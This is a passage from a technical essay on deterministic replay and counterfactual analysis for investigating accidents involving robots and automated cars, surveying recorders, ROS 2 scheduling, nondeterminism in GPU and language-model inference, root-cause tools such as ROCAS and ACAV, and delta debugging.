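3. Replace the real clock with a recorded one. rr intercepts the processor instruction that reads the time counter and logs each value, so that the program gets the old value again during replay. It also stops programs from using an instruction that generates random numbers.
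4. Fix the execution order. rr runs only one thread at a time and logs each switch between threads. To find the same point again, it counts the conditional branches (the yes-or-no jumps) that the processor has completed and compares the contents of the processor's registers.
5. Take snapshots, so that a replay can start in the middle of a run.

Since rr reproduces the program's memory exactly, a read of uninitialised memory returns the same leftover value on every replay. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, O'Callahan called it a "big assumption" that a processor gives the same results whenever it runs the same instructions from the same state. This is the assumption that F stays the same, applied to the hardware.

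Recording with rr made four of the five test programs 1.49 to 1.79 times slower. The fifth, a software build that starts thousands of short processes on several cores, ran 7.85 times slower, mostly because rr forced it onto one core and had to set up each new process. rr's website reports slowdowns as low as 1.2 times on Firefox's own tests. The compressed logs grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes a second. A robot's log would grow much faster because it would also include camera images.

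These overheads are easier to accept on a developer's desk than in a moving car. Software that must finish its work ten times a second and uses most of its cores would miss deadlines if it ran at half speed, and the car would then behave differently from the one engineers want to study. According to the 2017 report, rr could not run on ARM chips, which are common in robots, but its current installation notes list some of them as supported.

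Recording less of the system reduces the slowdown. *KRR* (Zhang, Gong and Fonseca, 2025) records only the kernel, the core of the operating system, instead of everything that runs on a virtual machine. With eight cores, a database and a large software build ran 1.52 to 2.79 times slower than normal while being recorded this way, compared with 8.97 to 29.94 times slower when the whole machine was recorded. The tool reproduced 17 Linux bugs, five of them serious security flaws. However, engineers can use these recordings to replay only the kernel, not the application running on top of it.

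Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, are hard to record because they can write directly to a program's memory at moments the recorder does not control. A faster recorder won't solve this. rr avoids the problem by denying programs direct access to the GPU. Undo, a commercial recorder, does not support programs that use GPU acceleration through one common driver, according to its documentation. Engineers can get round the problem by placing the recording boundary between the network and the planner, so that the recorder stores the detector's object lists and only the planner runs again. This replay can show exactly why the planner ignored a pedestrian on the list, but not why the detector missed one.

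### Snapshots and the ring buffer

Engineers can't replay a delivery robot's whole day if its ring buffer has overwritten the morning's images. They can instead start from a snapshot, a copy of the program's whole state at one moment, which takes the place of s(0) in the induction. If the recorder keeps 30 seconds of images but no snapshot, they have the inputs but no state to start from.

The snapshot interval also affects how long the buffer must be. If investigators want to replay the last W seconds and the recorder takes a snapshot every T seconds, the replay may have to start from a snapshot taken up to W + T seconds ago, so the recorder has to keep all inputs for that long. For eight cameras that together produce 1.5 gigabytes a second, a 30-second replay with snapshots ten seconds apart needs 40 seconds of images, or 60 gigabytes. Taking a snapshot every second cuts this to about 47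 gigabytes but copies the state ten times as often.

A snapshot must include the list of tracked objects, the current plan, the messages waiting in queues, the position in the random number sequence, and any memory a network carries from one image to the next. A snapshot without the queues, for example, could omit the only message about a pedestrian.

O'Callahan and colleagues found that rr can usually make a snapshot in less than ten milliseconds, because Linux copies a page of memory only when the program changes it. rr takes these snapshots during replay, and engineers use them to trace a wrong value back to the moment the program set it, by restoring an earlier snapshot and running forwards. Copying a live program is harder, because the operating system also holds part of its state, such as its open connections. For a robot, having each module write out its own state is probably easier.

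Some engineers may prefer to start the software empty and warm it up on several seconds of recorded data. This can recover the list of nearby objects, but not anything the robot learned earlier in the day. It also rarely reproduces the original state bit for bit, because a filter that blends each new reading into an average keeps a trace of all the old ones.

### Repeatable robot software

ROS 2 stores messages in files called bags, and a player program can publish them again in the same order. A bag preserves the messages' contents, but the operating system still influences when each node runs its callbacks during replay.

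*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that puts all the nodes into one process and runs their callbacks one at a time, in the order in which they become ready. The nodes read a simulated clock, which stands still while any callback is waiting and then jumps to the next timer. A slow computer therefore takes longer to finish but gives the same answer.

One test of determinism used a network of nodes in which each callback mixed its own identity, the simulated time, its input and the node's memory into a hash. Any change in order or timing would change the final hashes. Each callback also paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. A hundred runs on each of six processors, five from Intel and AMD and one from ARM, all gave identical hashes.

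They then replayed a recording of a real drive through a program that estimates a car's path from lidar data. Under ordinary ROS 2, the estimate had the same error on every run on one AMD processor, but the error varied from run to run on another AMD processor and an Intel one. On a slower ARM chip, the program could not keep up and lost track of the car. With RSLCPP, every run on every processor gave the same result.

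Sagmeister and colleagues concede that they tested determinism but did not prove it. The library cannot handle callbacks that wait for an answer from another node. They intend it for research, debugging and automated testing, not for working robots.

A replay can give the same result every time and still not match the accident. Suppose a robot hit a pedestrian because its planner read an object list just after the planner's timer fired. If RSLCPP processes the list before the timer, every replay will show the robot stopping. RSLCPP lets engineers delay messages by a set amount, which brings the timing closer to the robot's, but a fixed delay cannot reproduce delays that varied. Reproducing the actual run requires recording the order in which each node read its messages and following that order in the replay.

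Another solution is to have the robot process events in a fixed order while it is operating. Teper and colleagues convert ROS 2 software into a program in Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating other programs. Each event gets a logical time, which depends on settings such as "one millisecond after sending" rather than on when the message arrives. Each node handles events in order of logical time, and a fixed rule breaks ties. In the Autoware imitation, the order of all 15 pairs was the same in all 20 runs.

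The fixed order made the average reaction slower. After the first five seconds, the average time from lidar reading to control signal ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across runs under ordinary ROS 2, and from 100.8 to 100.9 under Lingua Franca. But the worst delay, which a safety engineer has to allow for, was about 102 milliseconds for both. Most of the extra delay arose because the lidar and planner timers fired together, so each reading arrived just too late for the planner and waited for its next turn. A designer could shift one of the timers to reduce this delay.

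The callbacks in this test did only a small amount of dummy arithmetic, so the test shows that the ordering works but not that full driving software would run on schedule. Some designs also remain unpredictable, such as those where two nodes send to the same channel and their messages can arrive in either order. The converter rejects such programs.

Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, set fixed times for reading and writing in a simulator. In their example, a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects from a detector. If the detector is slightly slow in one run, the command at 40 milliseconds depends on image 2 instead of image 3, and any resulting fault may not recur in the next test. Under their rule, each callback reads its input when a message or timer activates it and sends its output after a fixed delay, regardless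 of when the computation finishes. A callback with nothing to report sends an empty message, so the schedule does not depend on what the sensors saw. Huang and colleagues prove by induction over activation times that the behaviour depends on neither the computer nor the scheduling.

Knowing the schedule in advance also lets the simulator run independent callbacks in parallel. With 256 processor cores, it simulated ten seconds of a 64-vehicle fleet in 1.0 second, against 228 seconds when it ran one callback at a time. This speed helps engineers replay thousands of recorded drives. The proof assumes that each callback is deterministic by itself, which a neural network on a GPU may not be. Huang and colleagues also leave for future work applying the same schedule to a real robot, where a detector might take longer than its allotted time. Lingua Franca can detect a late message and trigger a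 warning or a stop. A recorder should log each overrun, because it can change what the machine does next.

### Repeatable neural networks

Language models that companies run on shared servers can give different results for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that this happens mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The GPU splits each long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks at the same time and combines the subtotals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits the sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had assumed that results varied because the blocks finished in a random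 order.

A car that runs its own network on one image of constant size avoids most of this problem. The problem returns if the software crops each detected object and classifies the crops as one batch, because the number of objects varies between images. An exact replay would form the same batches, but an engineer who feeds in the pedestrian's crop alone might get a different label. A robot that sends its instructions to a language model on a shared server is affected directly.

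Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, measured how batching affects a language model's calls to external tools, which it might use to operate a gripper. Two of 188 requests led to a different call when only the arrangement of the batch changed. Generated text varied more. With ordinary batching, only 53 percent of outputs agreed when the other requests in the batch changed, since one altered word affects everything that follows it.

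Even in a batch of one, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Qi and colleagues found this when they ran a prompt several times on an Nvidia H100 chip. At step 280, the score of one candidate word changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which put another word ahead. The gap of 0.125 is the smallest step that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, can represent at that size. Switching off one attention routine in Nvidia's software made the runs identical.

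One way to protect a request's output from the effects of other requests is to give the request a row of fixed width and a fixed place in the batch, while leaving the chip's standard routines unchanged. The chip then adds the request's numbers in the same order whatever the other requests contain. In tests, all protected outputs were identical, and running time rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of chip, software and batch size, and it requires repeatable arithmetic and an exact transfer of the model's stored state between the two stages of generation.

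*LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server generate text with fast, non-deterministic computation, then recompute short stretches to check them and roll back if the results differ. This could suit a robot that plans in words for several seconds before it moves. A robot cannot take back a movement, so it would have to wait for each check before acting, and a mismatch would lengthen the wait.

None of these methods makes it safe to replay on a different chip, as engineers often do on office computers. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each give the same results on every run and still disagree with each other. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical bits across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for a network's linear layers, which only multiply and add.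 For now, the safest course is to replay on the same model of computer as the machine's, with the same software libraries, so the log should name both.

Deterministic replay needs deterministic routines as well as a fixed random seed, although people often assume the seed is enough. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which repeats the random draws, from deterministic routines, which repeat the arithmetic. PyTorch, a neural network library, has a setting that uses deterministic routines where they exist and reports an error for operations known to have none. Developers can then find the problem before it causes an unexplained divergence in an accident investigation.

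### Four conditions, and what a street adds to them

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, state the conditions for exact replay unusually clearly, for groups of language-model agents that cooperate on tasks such as looking up facts on websites. Their logging system stores each response from the language model and each result from a tool, and returns the stored versions during replay. It guarantees an exact replay if four conditions hold:

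1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same.
2. The agents' internal steps are deterministic, given the same state, input and stored results.
3. The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
4. The replay returns a stored result only after checking that the current request matches the recorded one in position and content, and it also checks a hash of each replayed step.

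If a request does not match the log, the replay stops and reports the divergence. Luan and colleagues tested the system on 536 failed tasks. They replayed each one up to the step where it went wrong, then let the agents continue live without changing anything. The same failure recurred in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent when they restarted the task. Every replayed step matched the log, so the remaining differences mostly arose after the replay ended. In one case, Wikipedia's server refused a request that it had originally accepted. Most replays were short, with two or three steps in 71 percent of cases. The advantage over restarting grew to about 26 percentage points when there were at least nine steps to replay.

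Keeping the code and settings the same is fairly easy for a car or a robot, because hashes and archived files can identify them. Reproducing the starting state takes more work because it requires snapshots of a machine that has been moving for hours.

Making internal steps deterministic is much harder on a physical machine. Luan and colleagues keep the language model outside their boundary, so the replay excludes its varying arithmetic and only has to repeat ordinary program logic. But an engineer investigating why a detector missed a pedestrian has to run the detector again, which puts the GPU inside the boundary.

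Capturing every input is probably the hardest condition to meet. Agents exchange text, which takes little space, but a car's images fill storage quickly and its processors constantly switch between threads. Timing differences are also harmless for agents, which usually wait for their answers, so Luan and colleagues do not require network delays, clock times or the exact interleaving of threads to be the same. A car cannot wait, so if a hot processor slows down, the car may skip an image or plan from an old one. The delay then affects the car's behaviour as an input would. The recorder doesn't need to store the temperature, but it must log which image each step used.

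An agent's request comes before each stored result, so a changed request reveals a divergence immediately. A camera delivers images without any request. If the replayed software steers left where the robot steered right, the recorded images still show the view from the right, and the replay continues normally. Engineers therefore have to compare the replayed commands with the logged ones at every step and stop at the first mismatch. If the replay runs on a different chip, they may need to allow for small rounding differences, so the match is no longer bit-for-bit.

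Luan and colleagues warn that replaying a log does not restore the world outside the software. Replaying a stored "success" message shows the agent that it saved a file, but does not create the file. Engineers can reset a test website's server before letting the agents continue, but they can't return a pedestrian, a robot and passing traffic to their earlier positions. Continuing a run that involves them past the end of the recording therefore requires a simulator.

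## Replay with changes to find causes and fix faults

Engineers can also use a simulator for counterfactual replay, in which they rerun an accident with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. In why-because analysis, investigators have to work that out by reasoning, but with a good enough replay they can test it.

Lawyers call this the but-for test, because it asks whether the accident would have happened but for the fault. Let crash(s, w) be 1 if a machine running software s crashes in situation w, and 0 if it does not. A fault is a but-for cause if

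crash(s, w) = 1 and crash(s′, w) = 0

where s′ is the same software without the fault.

The unchanged software must fail in the replay as it did on the street. If it gets through the simulated situation safely, a safe run by the repaired software does not show that the repair worked. The change must also be modest, because software that keeps a robot from moving at all would prevent the accident without telling an investigator anything about the original fault. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a tool that searches for the causes of driving accidents, therefore accepts a software change only if the car follows almost the same path as before until shortly before the crash.

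### When the recording stops fitting

In a counterfactual replay, engineers deliberately change the logged commands, and the recorded data soon become wrong. Suppose repaired software brakes at 7 metres per second squared where the recorded car kept its speed. After t seconds the replayed car should be ½ × 7 × t² metres behind the recorded one, which is 3.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 0.9 metres after half a second and 3.5 metres after one second. The recorded images are out of place by that distance, and the recorded wheel speeds show a car that is not slowing down, so the software may brake harder.

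| Method | What the software senses after the change | What other road users do | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Recorded data | What they did in the recording | The data show the machine in the wrong place |
| Closed-loop simulation, recorded road users | Simulated images or object lists | What they did in the recording | People and cars ignore the machine's new behaviour |
| Closed-loop simulation, reactive road users | Simulated images or object lists | Whatever a model of their behaviour predicts | The answer depends on the model |
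| Images re-rendered by a neural network | Video generated for the new position | What they did in the recording, if the network preserves it | The network may leave out or invent objects |

Open-loop replay is the most trustworthy of these methods up to the first changed command, because everything the software has received by then is real. That can be enough for simple braking, since engineers can use the recorded data to find when the new version first brakes and calculate the rest. If a corrected version of Uber's software had commanded a stop 2.5 seconds before the Tempe impact, the car would have had about 48 metres left. Stopping from 44.6 mph in that distance takes a steady deceleration of 4.1 metres per second squared, well below the limit at which Uber's software delayed its braking.

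When the software makes further decisions after the change, engineers need a simulator to recalculate what the machine would sense from each new position. Simulated images are usually cleaner than real ones, so a detector that missed a pedestrian on a dark street may find her in the simulator. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the planner a list of objects directly, but this doesn't test the detector.

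The other road users are harder to handle. Suppose a car at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h) drove past a pedestrian without braking, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the simulation, repaired software stops the first car in two seconds. If the second car follows its recorded path, it never brakes and hits the stopped car 2.4 seconds after the first car began braking. The repair then appears to cause a crash, although most drivers would have braked. Simulated road users that react to the changed car avoid this mistake, but they depend on assumptions about how people drive.

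Neural networks can keep the look of the real street in a replay. A driving world model is a network that generates the video a car's camera would record after a chosen manoeuvre. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why these models give poor results for accidents when engineers use them in the usual way. The model receives the new manoeuvre and the video from before the change, and generates a plausible future. Suppose that in the recording a red car came out of a side street just after the point where the engineer makes the change. The input video doesn't show the red car, so the model often generates an empty junction.

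In the paper's notation, H is the video before the change, F⁺ is the recorded video after it, and a′ is the new manoeuvre. The usual method estimates p(Y | H, a′), the probability of each possible video Y given the earlier video and the new manoeuvre. An investigator instead wants p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺), the probability of each video that would have followed a′ in the situation the whole recording shows. The difference matters whenever the later video contains something nobody could have predicted from the earlier one.

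Zhang and colleagues measured the error on 186 cases they built in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene with the car moving differently to get the correct video. Their score is 0 for a video that resembles a run in which the event never happened and 1 for a video that matches the correct one. Two existing models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers moved the recorded pixels to where they would appear from the camera's new position and had the models fill in only the rest, the averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

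The corrected method covers about one second after the change and assumes that nobody reacts during that second, because drivers take roughly that long to respond. All the scored cases involve vehicles, and the car only speeds up, slows down or stops on its original path. The method keeps a map of which pixels came from the recording. An investigator should ask for this map, because a pedestrian or an empty pavement in the filled-in area is only a prediction by the network.

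### Three tools that search for causes

Even with a good simulator, somebody has to decide what to change. Three tools from 2022 to 2024 automate much of this search.

Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, built a recorder and replay tool for drones and small ground robots. A drone's sensors measure movement that the wind and the drone's own motors produce together. Engineers can't simply replay those readings to a drone with different settings, because its motors would have pushed differently. RVPlayer separates the two effects. A mathematical model predicts how the drone should accelerate under its motor commands, and the recorder attributes the rest to outside forces:

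effect of outside forces = measured acceleration − predicted acceleration

The simulator can then apply the same gusts to a drone with any settings. The recorder also uses the model to save space, writing rarely while the drone moves as predicted and up to 400 times a second when it does not. This made the log about 93 percent smaller than with a simple design.

In the paper's main example, an attacker changes a delivery drone's speed-control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies normally for days, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust. In replay, it stays in the air if the engineers either undo the setting change or remove the gust, but it still crashes if they undo an unrelated change. The setting and the gust therefore both pass the but-for test. Choi and colleagues call the setting the root cause and the gust its trigger. This distinction is sensible, since an operator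 can correct a setting but not the weather, though the replays alone do not establish it.

The tool found the cause of all 1,194 attacks that the researchers staged. The test was less varied than that number suggests, because 1,146 of the attacks inserted false satellite positions into recordings of car journeys. The 12 attacks on settings are more informative about counterfactual replay. Each log held ten changes of setting, and each change could be kept or undone, giving 1,024 combinations. A genetic algorithm, which builds new combinations out of the most successful earlier ones, found the harmful changes in 112 to 178 replays, which took between half an hour and two and a half hours.

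Choi and colleagues also checked their what-if replays against real flights, which is rarely possible. They changed three settings during a flight around a square, then repeated the flight the same day with different subsets of the changes left out, five times for each subset. The replays stayed close to the real flights. This is good evidence that the method works for a drone in open air, but it carries over less well to a car on a street, because a driver may respond to what the car does, whereas a gust blows much the same whatever the drone does.

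Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, look for causes in the log without running anything again. Their tool reads recordings from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It first discards stretches that have nothing to do with the crash, which removed 62 percent of the frames while keeping 94 percent of the safety-critical ones. For each remaining moment, it compares the path that the software predicted for another road user with the path that road user took later in the recording. It then checks for five kinds of causal event:

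1. The software wrongly decided that it could ignore the other road user.
2. It predicted the wrong path.
3. It chose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as overtaking at a junction.
4. It planned an unsafe speed.
5. The car did not follow the plan, for example because it skidded.

ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of 110 simulated crashes, and the other seven were light scrapes. The researchers then planted eight kinds of fault in Apollo and recorded 1,206 crashes. The tool identified the planted fault in 96 percent of crashes with a prediction fault and 86 percent of those with a planning fault. Most of the misses involved several linked events, such as a car wrongly deciding to overtake, speeding up and then skidding on a wet road.

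The tool doesn't test whether a crash would still have happened without a given event, so it can't separate causes from circumstances. It reported skidding in all 103 crashes because all of them took place in simulated rain or snow. Replaying each crash on a dry road would show whether skidding mattered. In the tests with planted faults, Sun and colleagues counted an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. That suits a fault that is present throughout a run, but it could miss a single bad decision that lasts a tenth of a second. The tool also relies on the software's own record of where other road users went, so it has no path to compare for a pedestrian the software never detected.

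ROCAS, a tool by Feng and colleagues, replays a crash with changes, first to the surroundings and then to the software. In one type of accident they examined, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 metres a second because it treated the car as stationary.

1. The tool rebuilds the crash in a simulator from the recorded positions of all the vehicles.
2. It changes the surroundings as little as possible until the crash disappears. Here, it was enough for the other car to move at 1.2 metres a second.
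3. It compares the messages between software modules in the crash and in the safe run, and picks the module whose output departed first. Here, this was the prediction module.
4. It searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the original crash. It found a threshold of 0.99 metres a second, below which Apollo treats a vehicle as stationary, and lowered it to 0.5.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. Step 3 cut the number of settings to search by 86 percent on average. Across 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types, which covered 137 of the accidents. In the other two types, no setting could have helped because the software lacked a necessary ability, such as a way to avoid being hit from behind while stopped.

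A change that prevents one crash may make the car worse elsewhere. In one of the accidents, LAV, an open-source research system, stopped suddenly because it responded to the wrong traffic light. ROCAS changed one setting, raising the probability of a hazard above which the car brakes from 0.1 to 0.9. The car would then drive through a light that its network was 80 percent sure was red. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 further runs and report that each changed setting did better than the original. But those runs were slightly altered copies of the original ones, so they may have included few real red lights. Before accepting a repair, engineers should replay it on a large sample of ordinary drives. Feng and colleagues say that the tool can help tune settings but does not fix the problem, and that a person still has to work out why the setting mattered.

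All 144 accidents in the ROCAS study were simulated, because companies keep their real crash data private. ROCAS also needs the driving system to be split into modules to find the fault within it. If a single neural network does all the driving, ROCAS can find only the object that set off the accident.

Later research changes the surroundings to study software that has learned to drive. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans a path from a list of objects, by removing one object at a time from a simulated scene, running the scene again and measuring how much the car's driving changes. The method needs no access to settings, so it would also work on a network that has none worth adjusting. It identifies which object the car responded to, but an engineer needs to know more than that to repair the network.

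### How developers debug driving software

Few of these tools seem to have reached working developers, although the evidence is thin. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shaw, Pennada and colleagues searched for research published between 2015 and February 2025 and screened the 2,000 most relevant of the 6,641 papers they found. Only 15, including ACAV and ROCAS, were about finding and repairing faults in driving software rather than testing whether it fails.

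Shaw and colleagues divide debugging into four problems:

- Simplification: find the smallest part of a scenario, in road users or in time, that still produces the failure.
- Localisation: find the module, message or line of code responsible.
- Explanation: describe how the failure came about in terms a person can follow.
- Repair: change as little as possible so that the failure no longer occurs.

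Of the 15 papers, seven tested a method only in a laboratory or on synthetic data, six used real data or real vehicles, and two analysed past bugs and their fixes in public code. Shaw and colleagues found no reports by practitioners about their own experience, so their study covers what researchers have proposed and little of developers' everyday work. In one exception, the developers of an autonomous race car worked through its logs by hand after a crash to reconstruct how the failure developed. In another, a team took a snapshot of a single software component at the moment of failure, so that a developer could load it and step through the code.

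Automated suggestions about where a fault lies do not necessarily save time. Shaw and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary software in which tools that rank suspicious lines of code often failed to shorten the repair, because developers do not work through code in ranked order. A shortened test case is probably easier to use, since developers can run it and watch the failure themselves.

### Delta debugging

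Delta debugging automatically shortens a failing run into a smaller test case by removing parts of it, replaying what is left and keeping any shorter version that still fails. For example, if a drone's log holds eight events and the drone crashes only when event 3 (a changed setting) and event 6 (a sharp turn in a gust) both occur, delta debugging can reduce the log to those two events.

1. The algorithm replays each half alone. Neither events 1 to 4 nor events 5 to 8 cause a crash.
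2. It cuts the run into quarters and leaves out one at a time. Without events 1 and 2 the drone still crashes, so the algorithm drops them.
3. It repeats this on the remaining six events. Leaving out 3 and 4, or 5 and 6, prevents the crash. Leaving out 7 and 8 does not, so it drops those.
4. It tries single events and drops 4 and 5. Removing either 3 or 6 now prevents the crash, so it stops.

Every remaining event passes the but-for test within the shortened run. That run may not be the shortest possible, because the algorithm stops once it can't remove any single event, and removing events in a different order might have produced a shorter one.

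The method assumes that one replay settles whether a shortened run fails. For many machines it doesn't, because thread timing and the other sources of variation in replay can make the same test pass once and fail the next time. The algorithm might then discard an essential event after one unlucky failure, or keep a useless one after one lucky pass. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, replace the single replay with a statistical comparison. They run each shortened test 30 times and sort the failures into groups, so that a robot leaving the track at one bend does not count as the same failure as leaving it at another. They keep the shortened test if it passes two checks:

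- It produces the original failure about as often as the full test, or more often, according to Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions.
- Its failures have similar measurements, such as where they happened, according to the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of values.

Running each shortened test 30 times is slow, so a faster version of the method runs it once and carries on if the failure looks typical. It does the full 30 runs only if the single run does not reproduce the failure, and at the end to confirm the result. If that confirmation fails, it goes back to a longer test it saved earlier.

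The researchers tried this on software that assigns lifts to passengers, using six full days of real traffic from two buildings. They also tried it on a simulated rover that a neural network steered round three tracks. The lift software's behaviour varies because it uses random numbers, and the rover's varies because of its simulator and delays in processing images and passing messages. The faster version took less time on average and generally produced shorter tests.

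The shortened tests also reproduced the failures more often than the full tests did. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run gives random variation more chances to prevent the failure, and that cutting irrelevant stretches removes those chances. This is plausible, but some of the gain probably comes from the method itself, which rejects shortened tests that fail less often than the original. The second check also doesn't establish that the two sets of failures are alike, because 30 runs may be too few to detect a difference.

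Their version shortens a run only by starting it later. On the rover, for instance, the algorithm moves the starting point along the track towards the place where the rover goes wrong. This suits failures that develop in one continuous stretch. For the drone that crashed days after an attacker changed its setting, the shortened test would have to include all the days in between. The original form of delta debugging could keep the two events and drop everything else.

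The but-for test needs the same adjustment when runs vary. Suppose 24 of 30 replays crash with a fault and 3 of 30 crash without it. If the fault never prevents a crash, about 3 of the 24 crashes would have happened anyway, and the fault caused the other 21. The probability that the fault was a but-for cause of the real accident is then 21/24, or about 88 percent, provided the replays vary in the same way as conditions on the street did.

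### Two faults that would each have been enough

Suppose a delivery robot's detector misses a pedestrian, its brakes have also failed, and it hits her. If investigators repair only the detector in the replay, the robot commands a stop that its brakes can't carry out. If they repair only the brakes, it never commands a stop. The robot hits her in both replays, so the but-for test gives the absurd result that neither fault caused the accident.

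The drone case is the opposite, because the crash required both the changed setting and the gust. The table gives the expected replay result for each case.

| Replay | Robot: either fault is enough | Drone: both factors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | Crash | Crash |
| First one removed | Crash | No crash |
| Second one removed | Crash | No crash |
| Both removed | No crash | No crash |

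Removing one factor at a time identifies both of the drone's causes and neither of the robot's. Adding one factor at a time to a safe run does the reverse. Either of the robot's faults causes a crash when added alone, but the drone flies safely in calm air with the bad setting and in wind with the right one. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses the adding method for objects around a car. In its example, a car waiting to turn left at a junction has to stop for two objects. Adding either object alone to an empty junction makes the car stop, so both count as relevant. Under the removal method in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, neither would count, because the car would still have waited after either one was removed.

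Engineers should therefore test in both directions, or look for the smallest set of changes that prevents the crash. For the robot, that set contains both repairs. The drone has two such sets of one change each, so a search that stops at the first would report only one cause. ROCAS searches the settings of one module at a time, so it cannot find a change that prevents the crash when two faults in different modules are each enough to cause it.

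Mistakes in finding causes can also lead engineers to undo repairs that worked. An engineer who repairs the robot's detector, replays the accident and sees the robot hit the pedestrian again may conclude that the repair failed, even though the object list would show that the detector now finds the pedestrian. Engineers should therefore check whether each module's output is right as well as whether the crash disappears.

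### A driver who might have reacted differently

A recording can't show how another driver would have responded to something that did not happen. In the earlier example, the car that brakes for a pedestrian has another car 20 metres behind it. If the second driver brakes just as hard after a delay of r seconds, the second car travels 14 × r metres further than the first before it stops. It therefore hits the first car if r is more than about 1.4 seconds. An investigator can't establish how quickly this driver would have reacted, but can report the 1.4-second limit and compare it with measured reaction times.

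Varying the uncertain response and reporting where the outcome changes is more honest than choosing one model of the driver. *CounterScene* (2026) generates responses at the dangerous end of the range. In one recorded scene, a car from a side road gives way to the automated car. The method identifies the decision to yield as the important factor, removes that car's safety margin and lets it pull out, which leads to a crash while the rest of the scene develops normally. Competing methods either left the other car yielding as before or disturbed its movement at random, which in another scene made a car veer off course. Such unrealistic behaviour can make a sound repair look dangerous or a bad one look safe.

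A generated crash shows that a bad outcome was possible, but not how likely it was, because the method is designed to produce crashes. To estimate the likelihood, investigators would need data on how often drivers yield in similar places, and the estimate would apply to drivers in general, not to the person who was there.

The time between the change and the accident also matters. If the repaired software brakes half a second before a collision, other road users have almost no time to react, so replaying their recorded movements is reasonable. If it slows down ten seconds before, a pedestrian may see the slower car and step out sooner, or wait for it to pass. Investigators can then be fairly confident that the repaired software would have detected the pedestrian and braked, but much less confident about whether the two would have met.

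## Whether a record explains a neural network's decision

Counterfactual replay can show that a neural network's mistake caused a crash without showing why the network made the mistake. The claim in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that recorded internal states would reveal "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly rests on four premises:

1. The recorder holds the robot's internal states from the moments before the accident.
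2. A person can read those states.
3. The states caused the robot to act as it did.
4. The cause that the investigator is looking for lies inside the machine.

The premises fare differently in three kinds of machine.

| Premise | Modular software | One network from camera to steering | Robot directed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Yes, if the recorder keeps intermediate results | Only if someone stores or recomputes them | Any text it writes, yes; the rest as for the single network |
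| Readable | Object lists and rules, yes; the inside of the detector, no | Not without special tools | The text, yes; the rest, no |
| Caused the act | Yes, where the next module works only from them | Yes as a whole, but it is unclear which ones mattered | The text may have had little influence |
| Cause inside the machine | Sometimes only partly | May lie in the training data | May lie in the instructions, tools or training data |

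The 2017 claim is sound for an ethical governor that chooses only by its written rules, because the logged rule is the reason for the choice. A log can also explain some decisions in modular driving software. For example, a planner that receives only an object list cannot react to a pedestrian who is missing from it. But the detector that made the list is usually a neural network, so the log cannot explain in the same way why the detector missed the pedestrian.

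The same paper is too harsh in calling any explanation of a network that is short enough for a person "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie". A network may weigh a million features, so a short explanation must omit nearly all of them, but one such as "The car braked for the pedestrian" can still be true, provided that investigators have a way to check it.

### Recomputing the internal states

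An activation is the number that one unit of a network produces for a given input. Large networks produce too many activations to store. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a fairly small driving network that turns each camera image into 1,024 patches, each represented by 384 numbers. Storing that one layer's activations at four bytes a number and ten images a second would take about 57 gigabytes an hour.

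The log can leave out activations because each layer's activations depend only on the previous layer's and on the weights. An engineer can recompute them all by running the archived weights on the recorded images, as long as the arithmetic repeats exactly. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an undated essay about software agents, makes this argument and concludes that a recorder needs only a checksum of the model, the random seed, a hash of the input and similar details. But a hash can only confirm an input, not recreate it, so a robot's recorder still has to keep the images.

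Some activations are worth storing to check a replay. The network that Gagvani and colleagues studied collects the information it uses for planning in one row of 384 numbers. Four successive blocks each update this row, and storing all four versions takes about 6 kilobytes per decision, or 220 megabytes an hour, roughly as much as an object list. If a replay reproduces them bit for bit, the other activations that fed into them almost certainly match the originals too.

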